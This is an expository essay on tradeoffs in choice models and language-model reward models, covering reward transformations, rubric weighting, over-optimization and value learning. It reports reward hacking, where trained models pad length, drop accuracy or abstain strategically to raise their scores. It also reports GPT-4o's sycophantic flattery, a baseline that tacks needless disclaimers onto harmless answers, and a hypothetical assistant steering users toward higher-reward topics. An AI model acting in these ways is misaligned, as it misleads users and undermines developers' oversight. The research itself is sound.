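Tabular foundation models are large networks that can make predictions from almost any table of data. They often predict choices better than a logit, but they can get the effect of price badly wrong. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, tested two of them, TabPFN and Mitra, on choices among wearable devices. Raising a device's price lowered its predicted probability of being chosen in only 41 percent of test cases for TabPFN and 46 percent for Mitra.

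Their remedy adds the foundation model's predictions to a logit:

V = (weighted sum of attributes) + g(q)

Here q is the list of choice probabilities that the foundation model predicts for one person in one situation, and g is a small network that turns q into a correction for each option. Training has two stages:

1. Leave out g and fit the logit, with the weight on cost forced to be negative.
2. Freeze the logit's weights and fit only g.

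They prove that the MRS between two attributes in the weighted sum is then exactly the logit's, whatever g is. When an attribute increases by one unit, V changes by the attribute's weight plus any change in g(q). If q stays fixed, so does g(q), and the MRS depends only on the weights.

The commuter's weights are −0.10 per dollar and −0.045 per minute. If the correction adds 1.2 to the utility of driving because the foundation model has learned that people like her usually drive, her probability of driving rises from 0.62 to 0.85, but an hour is still worth 27 dollars to her. Her elasticity with respect to the cost of driving changes from −0.23 to −0.09, which the proof allows because it covers only ratios and signs.

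The table gives the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly for people who were not in the training data.

| Data | Logit | Mitra alone | Logit with Mitra's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 64.8 | 69.8 | 70.5 |
| London trips | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.2 |
| Wearable devices | 62.8 | 67.1 | 66.1 |

The combined model keeps most of the gain in accuracy. On Swissmetro, the gain over the logit was 12.6 points when the same people appeared in training and test data, and 5.7 points for new people.

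The drawback of this guarantee is that, with q fixed, the foundation model cannot change the estimated tradeoff between time and money, so it cannot correct any mistake in the logit's exchange rate. In London, the logit valued an hour of driving at £39. TasteNet, which predicted choices better on the same data, gave a median of £25.

If the analyst instead reruns the foundation model after each change in price or time, the guarantee no longer holds. The value of time for a typical trip then differed from the logit's by 10 to 38 percent, depending on the data, the travel mode and the foundation model. In 8 of 10 training runs on the London data, the combined model predicted that people would drive more if driving became more expensive.

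### Why both parts cannot be trained together

Wang, Sun and colleagues prove that fitting the weights and the correction at the same time can leave the weights undetermined. Suppose the cost of each option can be worked out from q. Training could then change the commuter's weight on dollars from −0.10 to −0.04 and have g subtract the missing 0.06 per dollar. Every prediction on the training data would stay the same, but the apparent value of time would rise from 27 to 67.50 dollars an hour. This is a simpler form of the non-identification problem in the Singapore networks.

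In their experiments, joint training shrank the cost weight by a factor of 2.8 to 4.3 on the two travel datasets. On Swissmetro, the value of time fell from about 92 francs an hour to between 66 and 74. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly, so checking it would not have exposed the problem. The theorem does not fully explain these results, because the cost could never be recovered exactly from q. On the wearables data, where the price could be recovered from q most accurately, the weight roughly doubled.

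The two-stage design is hard to carry over to reward models. A developer could add a black-box reward model's score to a weighted sum of errors and length, but an added error would then change both parts, because the black box would also have to score each new response. The exchange rate would no longer be the ratio of the weights. A correction that depended only on the prompt would avoid this problem, but it would add the same constant to every response and so have no effect. TasteNet's approach transfers better because the prompt can change the weights.

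### When helpfulness can pay for harm

Adding a helpfulness score to a harmlessness score makes the tradeoff between them the same for every response. A five-point gain in helpfulness offsets a five-point loss in harmlessness, however dangerous the response already is.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a remedy from economics. The Inada conditions describe a person for whom more bread is always better, but for whom an extra slice is worth an enormous amount when starving and almost nothing when full. Their Inada Reward Transformation bends each score r in a similar way before the scores are added:

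- Above a threshold τ, the new score is ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or ln(r − τ + 1) when γ is 1.
- At or below the threshold, it is β × (r − τ).

The threshold τ marks a satisfactory score, γ sets how quickly further gains lose value, and β sets how heavily shortfalls count. (This β is unrelated to the drift penalty in RLHF.) The researchers chose τ = 0, γ = 1 and β = 2 from a small grid of values. With these values, a positive score r becomes ln(r + 1), and a negative score doubles.

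Two invented responses show the effect. A is helpful but harmful, and B is moderately good on both counts.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Transform harmlessness only | Transform both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −3 | 3 | 0 | −4.05 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.69 | 1.79 |

A and B tie under the plain sum, and B scores higher in both transformed versions. But the experiment transformed only harmlessness, and in that version A wins again once its helpfulness exceeds 8.69. Enough helpfulness can still offset any amount of harm, though each point of harm now takes two points of helpfulness to offset instead of one. When both scores are transformed, A would need a helpfulness score of about 2,420 to win. Setting γ to 2 for helpfulness would stop it from offsetting unlimited harm, because transformed helpfulness could then never exceed 1.

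The slope below the threshold is also constant, whereas the Inada conditions require it to grow without limit. So a fall from −1 to −2 carries the same penalty as a fall from −10 to −11.

The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, with and without the transformation, and used a larger Gemma model to compare the results. Excluding ties, the version trained with the transformation won 75 percent of harmlessness comparisons and 52 percent of helpfulness comparisons. On harmlessness, 55 percent of comparisons were ties, so the transformed version won about 34 percent of all comparisons and lost about 11 percent.

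The baseline was easy to beat. When asked about hot dog toppings, for example, it added "I am an AI language model and I am not a doctor." It also gave the two scores equal weight, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of diminishing returns from the effect of weighting harm more heavily. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed the diminishing returns but kept the double penalty, the win rates were 65 percent for harmlessness and 60 percent for helpfulness, which is arguably as good. When they kept the diminishing returns but removed the double penalty, the helpfulness win rate dropped to 7 percent, and they found that the model was dodging questions.

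The developer also needs to calibrate the harmlessness scores before applying the threshold, because each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary constant. Without calibration, a score of zero can mean "safe" on one prompt and "dangerous" on another.

A harder limit is possible when violations can be counted. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) uses a gate that nearly switches off the reward of an agent that breaks too many rules. In the strictest version, a single violation multiplies the task reward by about 0.0025 and subtracts 10 points. The designers chose all these numbers by hand, and anyone can read and dispute them.

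### Can an auditor read the weights of a rubric?

Many recent reward systems use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one, and others predict a few named attributes. Both kinds usually state their weights openly, which is an advantage over ordinary reward models. Tests of two production models with *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the inside of reward models, found that dividing the score among internal components did not predict which components causally affected it.

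Stated weights can still be misleading. Wang, Wu and colleagues built Multi-Head ProbeRM, a reward model that scores accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context from 1 to 5 and averages the five scores with equal weight. To test the scores, they had a language model damage 200 responses in one respect at a time, and people checked the edits. Damaging clarity lowered the clarity score by 0.93 and the compliance score by 0.86, and those two drops alone took 0.36 off the average. Damaging accuracy lowered the accuracy score by only 0.15 and no other score by more, so it took at most 0.15 off the average. The edits may not have been equally severe, but equal weights do not mean that accuracy and clarity count equally in practice.

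*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the discrepancy. A criterion's effective weight is its stated weight times the gap between the judge's average score for responses that meet the criterion and its average score for those that do not. If the gap is 20 points for "gives the right dose" and 5 for "has a kind tone", the dose counts four times as much as the tone when their stated weights are equal. When one small model was the judge, the gap averaged 22 points across criteria, with a standard deviation of about 9. An auditor can therefore calculate the effective weights, but only with labels that show which responses truly meet each criterion.

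Equalising the gaps does not solve the problem. When Fan and colleagues equalised them using the true labels, the share of response groups that the judge ranked perfectly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent, because dividing by a small gap also magnifies the noise in that criterion. The importance weights supplied with the benchmark improved the rankings in four of ten settings and worsened them in four, compared with equal weights.

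### Cheap criteria and expensive ones

A weighted sum of criteria has the same weakness as a sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this weakness on medical questions by editing a language model's answers and recording how the reward changed. The second column uses the usual weighted sum. The third column gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. The last column, ProRubric, also rewrites each group and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

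| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A harmless paraphrase changed each reward by about one point. Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice lowered the reward by too little to distinguish from that change, and naming one extra item more than offset the loss.

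As one would expect from these numbers, training a small model on the weighted sum raised its score on the detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had written and that training had not used. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Changing the weights left the score on the physicians' criteria at 25.3. Grouping the rubric criteria raised it to 34.9, and ProRubric raised it to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Credit still adds up across groups, so a long answer can earn points in one group that make up for a failure in another.

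Having the judge read the whole checklist and then give one overall score worked about as well, at 36.7. But this removes the explicit weights, so an auditor would again have to infer the exchange rates from edited answers. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar failure of weighted sums: the total reward rose through better formatting and length while answers became less accurate.

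Other designs limit compensation differently. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, uses fixed weights for each type of task but gives a penalty score when an agent breaks a non-negotiable rule. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adjusts the credit for each criterion according to the criteria it depends on. An auditor of either design has to read the rules for combining criteria as well as the weights.

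### Someone has to name the attributes

Every guarantee in this section covers only attributes that someone listed in advance. Listing them is easy for a train journey, where time and cost are obvious candidates, but much harder for text. Wang, Wu and colleagues derived their five attributes from just 70 pairs of responses to general questions. The medical rubrics had no criterion against needless tests, so responses lost no points for recommending them.

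A developer can make a weaker assumption. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) assumes only that an evaluator's overall score never falls when the score on a criterion rises. A model built on this assumption is guaranteed to be monotonic, but it can learn any exchange rates between criteria, including absurd ones and ones that change with the level of each criterion.

Learning the weights from data can also go wrong, but when the weights are explicit, readers can see the problem and know to distrust the model. In *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026), a regression on software reviews gave expertise and specificity negative weights and put 79 percent of the weight on length.

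Scoring attributes separately does not have to reduce accuracy. Multi-Head ProbeRM averaged 66.0 and 68.1 percent on four benchmarks at its two sizes, slightly better than a version that predicted only the overall average. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) found that attribute scores can help prevent a language model from exploiting its reward, but that low-quality ones limit the whole system's performance.

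The guarantees also apply to the measured attribute, which for text is usually another network's estimate. Multi-Head ProbeRM's reward always rises with its accuracy score, but when the researchers made 200 responses less accurate, that score went up for 24 of them.

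## What incoherent tradeoffs mean for value learning

Value learning means inferring what people want from their choices or judgments so that an AI system can pursue it. A fault in a reward model's tradeoffs matters more than a similar fault in a travel forecast, because training pushes a language model toward text that scores higher, including any text that the reward model overrates. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, a reward model can be accurate on average and still mislead, because optimization concentrates on responses whose scores are far too high.

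### How optimization finds a small fault

Suppose 1 percent of a language model's responses contain several invented details, and the reward model scores these responses above all the others. Only about 2 percent of random test pairs contain one response of each kind, so the reward model could still rank the other 98 percent correctly. But a developer who draws N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will get a faulty response with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 10 percent for N = 10 and 63 percent for N = 100.

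The effect on average quality also depends on the other 99 percent of responses. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the result of best-of-N sampling depends only on the average true quality at each percentile of the reward model's score. The percentile u (from 0 to 1) of the best of N independent draws has density N × u^(N−1). If quality equals u for the ordinary responses and zero for the faulty ones, the average quality of the chosen response is N / (N + 1) × 0.99^(N+1).

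| Responses drawn | Chance of choosing a faulty one | Average quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Quality peaks at 9 or 10 draws and then collapses, although the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimization.

### Evidence that reward models fail under pressure

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for human labels. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the labellers. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices. The researchers then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, following these formulas:

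best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized language model and the original, and a and b are fitted constants. The first formula peaks at d = a / (2b). Gao and colleagues chose it using data for up to 1,000 draws, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A drift penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model.

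More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score reached at any number of draws up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Across this 500-fold range of data, that square root rises only from 2.5 to 3.6.

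The plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy, so the evidence is stronger for sharply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. Under their theory, the divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-N, the divergence is about log N − 1, so ten times as many comparisons would justify roughly ten times as many draws.

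The gold scores in both studies came from another reward model. As Gao and colleagues point out, such experiments miss any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

Over-optimization also appears on tasks with right answers. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a legal-reasoning model's proxy reward while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model's answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The paper's full title calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", so some of the lost accuracy may come from declining to answer. Early in the run, when the model had barely drifted from its starting point by the usual measure, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions had already fallen from 50 to 33 percent, so a small divergence does not rule out over-optimization.

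The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, and that correcting for length did not help. Developers can collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model as the language model changes, but each round helps less than the last, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

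None of these experiments measured exchange rates or counted sign violations. They show that imperfect reward models fail under enough optimization pressure, but not that incoherent ones fail sooner.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling the update back three days later.

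OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights help shape the resulting behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that these changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the sycophancy in combination. The company believed they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. Its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), emphasised that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

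An invented example shows how a shift in weights could have this effect. Suppose flattery lowers the primary signal by 0.5 points and raises the user-feedback signal by 1 point. If the feedback signal has a weight of 0.2, flattery changes the total reward by −0.3. At a weight of 0.8, it changes the total by +0.3, so training now encourages flattery, even though neither signal has changed and the total has a perfectly stable exchange rate at each weight.

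OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave the signals or say that any signal was incoherent, so the case is evidence about the balance between signals rather than about irregular scores. Researchers sometimes call an error in this balance misweighting. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a taxonomy that separates misweighting from ontological and scope errors, two other ways a reward can misstate the goal.

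Checks on the finished model did not stop the release. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. Comparing the total reward's exchange rate between agreement and accuracy before and after the update might have revealed a shift, but only if someone had thought to include agreement as an attribute.

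Even then, a developer could not have predicted the outcome from the weights alone. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to produce business process diagrams, with separate rewards for syntax, meaning and readability. Tripling the weight on syntax gave a Llama model its lowest syntactic quality. A developer therefore has to test the trained language model as well as its reward.

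### A coherent score can be wrong

Random errors in a reward model need not make optimization harmful. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Gao and colleagues show that expected quality then rises by half as much as the proxy score, so more optimization never lowers expected quality.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their gold scores mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a proxy may learn that length is always good. Optimization then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

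That proxy could be entirely coherent, like the invented score that always accepts one error for 400 extra words. Over-optimization requires the reward model's error to grow in the direction of optimization. This can happen when the score is nonlinear where people's values are linear, or the reverse.

Coherence still helps in practice because consistent mistakes are easier to find. An auditor can detect a stable but excessive reward for length on almost any set of prompts, and a developer may be able to fix it by changing one weight. By contrast, an auditor who checks one random response to each of 100 prompts has a 37 percent chance of missing a fault that affects only 1 percent of responses.

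### Which faults does optimization reach?

Under best-of-N sampling, a faulty response can win with any lead, however small, but in reinforcement learning the size of the lead matters. Suppose faulty responses have a starting probability p and all lead the others by the same amount. At the exact optimum given in the first section, they make up half of the output when

lead = β × ln((1 − p) / p)

With a drift penalty weight β of 0.1, the required lead is 0.46 points if the fault affects 1 percent of responses, and 1.38 points if it affects one in a million.

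A variation on an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how the same fault can be harmless or serious. A language model gives responses X, Y and Z with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward puts a 60 percent weight on acceptability and a 40 percent weight on a spurious feature that only Z has, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

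| Penalty weight β | Probability of Z | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.47 |

With the stronger penalty, training helps because it mostly shifts probability from Y to X. With the weaker one, Z takes over.

Some faults will never matter. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-N can choose only from what the original language model writes, so its chance of finding a rare fault depends on the fault's starting probability and the number of draws. If a fault has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each draw, the best of 100 has a 0.01 percent chance of finding it. The upturn in the Singapore demand curves above 25 dollars, where data were sparse, is similarly harmless to a planner who never considers such prices.

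Reinforcement learning offers less protection because each update builds on the previous one. A language model that rarely invents five details may first learn to invent one, then two, if each addition raises its reward. An auditor should therefore repeat the tests on responses from later in training. A test on one language model's responses may also be weak evidence about another's. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that a reward model that works well for training one language model can work badly for another.

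Counting all ranking mistakes equally also hides which ones matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* found that "harm-aware" versions of accuracy, which account for how much a mistake harms training, better predicted which reward model would produce the better language model. The result held with two sets of prompts and with a separate language model as judge. An auditor could similarly give more weight to sign violations among high-scoring responses.

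### When people's own choices are inconsistent

A reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would reproduce their inconsistencies. People often judge a medical treatment more favourably when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. If labellers do this, an accurate reward model's exchange rate between risk and cost will change with the wording, so the model will fail the stable-MRS test.

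An accurate model may also have to fail the single-scale test, because human preference data can contain cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes a preference model that can represent cycles and that outperformed Bradley–Terry reward models on several benchmarks, including one with cyclic preferences. Some cycles in human data come from pooling people who are each consistent, but a developer who wants to predict the pooled choices still needs a model that can represent those cycles.

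A forecaster should reproduce people's mistakes, but a value learner has to decide which choices were mistakes, and the choices alone cannot settle this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour fits equally well with the theory that people try to get what they want and the absurd theory that they try to avoid it. In the logit formula, reversing the sign of every weight and also assuming that people tend to choose the worse option leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The exchange rates stay the same too, because the sign changes cancel in each ratio. So even the claim that labellers dislike errors depends on an assumption about how they choose.

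Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people use limited time and attention sensibly. A value learner could then give more weight to choices made after longer thought. Suppose labellers with 30 seconds per comparison accept one error in exchange for 400 extra words, but demand 2,000 when they have time to check the facts. Both rates are coherent, but the second seems a better guide to what they want.

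Thinking longer will not always settle the matter. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people have preferences at several levels and over different time horizons, and that it is unclear which level should have authority. Someone may enjoy flattery today and next year regret having relied on it. Many researchers avoid the question. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on "preferences" instead.

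### Choices that do not reveal an exchange rate

Sometimes people have no exchange rate between two goods. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without considering them equally good, which philosophers call a preferential gap. Adding a small bonus to one option can help distinguish a gap from a tie. If the options were exactly equal, an extra 100 dollars would decide the choice, but in a gap it might make no difference.

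Forced choices hide this distinction. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) considers someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. The person may prefer Lisbon, have picked it arbitrarily, or have formed a preference while deciding, and the choice looks the same in all three cases. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that forcing such choices can make a fully rational person look irrational, and recommends letting people say that they cannot compare the options.

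In the running example, suppose people split evenly between a correct answer and a longer one with an error, whether the longer answer has 200 extra words or 900. Fitting a logit could absorb this flat region as noise and produce a single rate somewhere inside it. An auditor would describe the choices better by reporting the whole range. A neutral option in the survey would help show whether people are indifferent or unable to compare the answers, though labellers might also use it to avoid a difficult judgment.

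One argument for imposing a complete ranking is that gaps leave an agent open to exploitation. For example, an agent that cannot compare Lisbon with Barcelona might swap a trip to Lisbon with free breakfast for a trip to Barcelona, then swap that for a trip to Lisbon without breakfast, and end up worse off than it began. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the agent can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. That answers the argument, but the rule may also make the agent behave as if it had ranked the cities all along, which would reduce the practical benefit of leaving the ranking incomplete.

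According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made the stronger claim that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If he was right, there are no correct weights for a reward model to learn. A model can still predict how people choose between such values, but accurate predictions would not show that its implied exchange rate was right.

### Values that people refuse to trade

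Some values work as limits. A patient may reject an answer with a wrong drug dose no matter how much extra detail it contains. The MRS between detail and a correct dose is then infinite, and a model with a smooth, finite rate is wrong even if that rate is stable. If every labeller rejects the wrong dose, the best-fitting logit weight is also infinite, but developers usually stop training early or penalise large weights, which keeps the weight finite. The fitted model might therefore score an answer with a wrong dose above a correct one if it had 5,000 extra words, which a language model can easily write. The Inada transformation, with the settings used in the published experiment, would increase the number of words needed but keep it finite.

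Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two ways to represent a limit. A lexicographic ordering compares responses on safety first and uses helpfulness only to break ties. Constrained optimisation selects the most helpful response among those that meet a safety standard.

Lexicographic orderings and constraints are both difficult to apply when the harm is uncertain. Nearly any answer about medicine has some chance of misleading someone. Under a strict lexicographic ordering, reducing that chance from 0.0002 to 0.0001 would justify any loss of helpfulness, and the safest response might always be to refuse. A constraint avoids this by allowing, say, a risk of up to 0.001, but someone has to choose that number by weighing the harm against the help. The tradeoff then moves from individual responses to the choice of threshold, where more people can see and debate it.

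An auditor can test for a limit directly by adding more and more useful material to a response that breaks it and checking whether that response ever outscores a safe one. Passing shows only that the limit holds for the amounts tested, so the test should include more useful material than a language model in training is likely to write.

### Where a single score is reasonable

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept reward models that give a single score for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Their examples include time against comfort when planning travel, and correctness against verbosity in mathematics homework. The exchange rate between errors and length is close to the second example, so the econometric tests are appropriate for that tradeoff.

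Their concern grows when a system acts across many situations. They show that an AI system that adds up rewards over a long period has an incentive to steer its user toward whatever yields the most reward. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores is harmless while the prompt is fixed, but it could matter a great deal if an assistant can influence what its user asks next. If responses to requests for poems happened to score ten points higher than responses to requests for medical advice, the assistant would gain reward by moving the user from medical advice to poems. None of the four coherence tests would detect this, because they all compare responses to the same prompt.

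Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning general assistants with standards suited to their social role and negotiated by the people they affect, rather than with preferences. *Position* (2026) also rejects preference matching. It argues for aligning AI with human aspirations rather than human flaws, and notes that training on human feedback often produces sycophancy.

In *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, Pattison (2025) defends the current practice of training on human feedback. He borrows a distinction from political philosophy between theories that first describe a perfectly just society and those that start by fixing visible injustices. Training on human feedback resembles the second kind, since labellers say which of two responses is better and developers repair harms as they find them. In the published version, Pattison argues that continual revision and local judgments about tradeoffs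 are strengths when people disagree about values.

The GPT-4o case gives both sides some support. OpenAI noticed the problem and started to withdraw the update within days, without a complete theory of what a good assistant should be. But user comparisons had helped get the update approved, and OpenAI gave testers' doubts less weight than the favourable numbers. Repairing harms one at a time works only if someone can recognise them and the damage is reversible. Before a language model learns to exploit a reward model, an exchange-rate audit could help developers recognise potential harms by showing what the reward model trades away.
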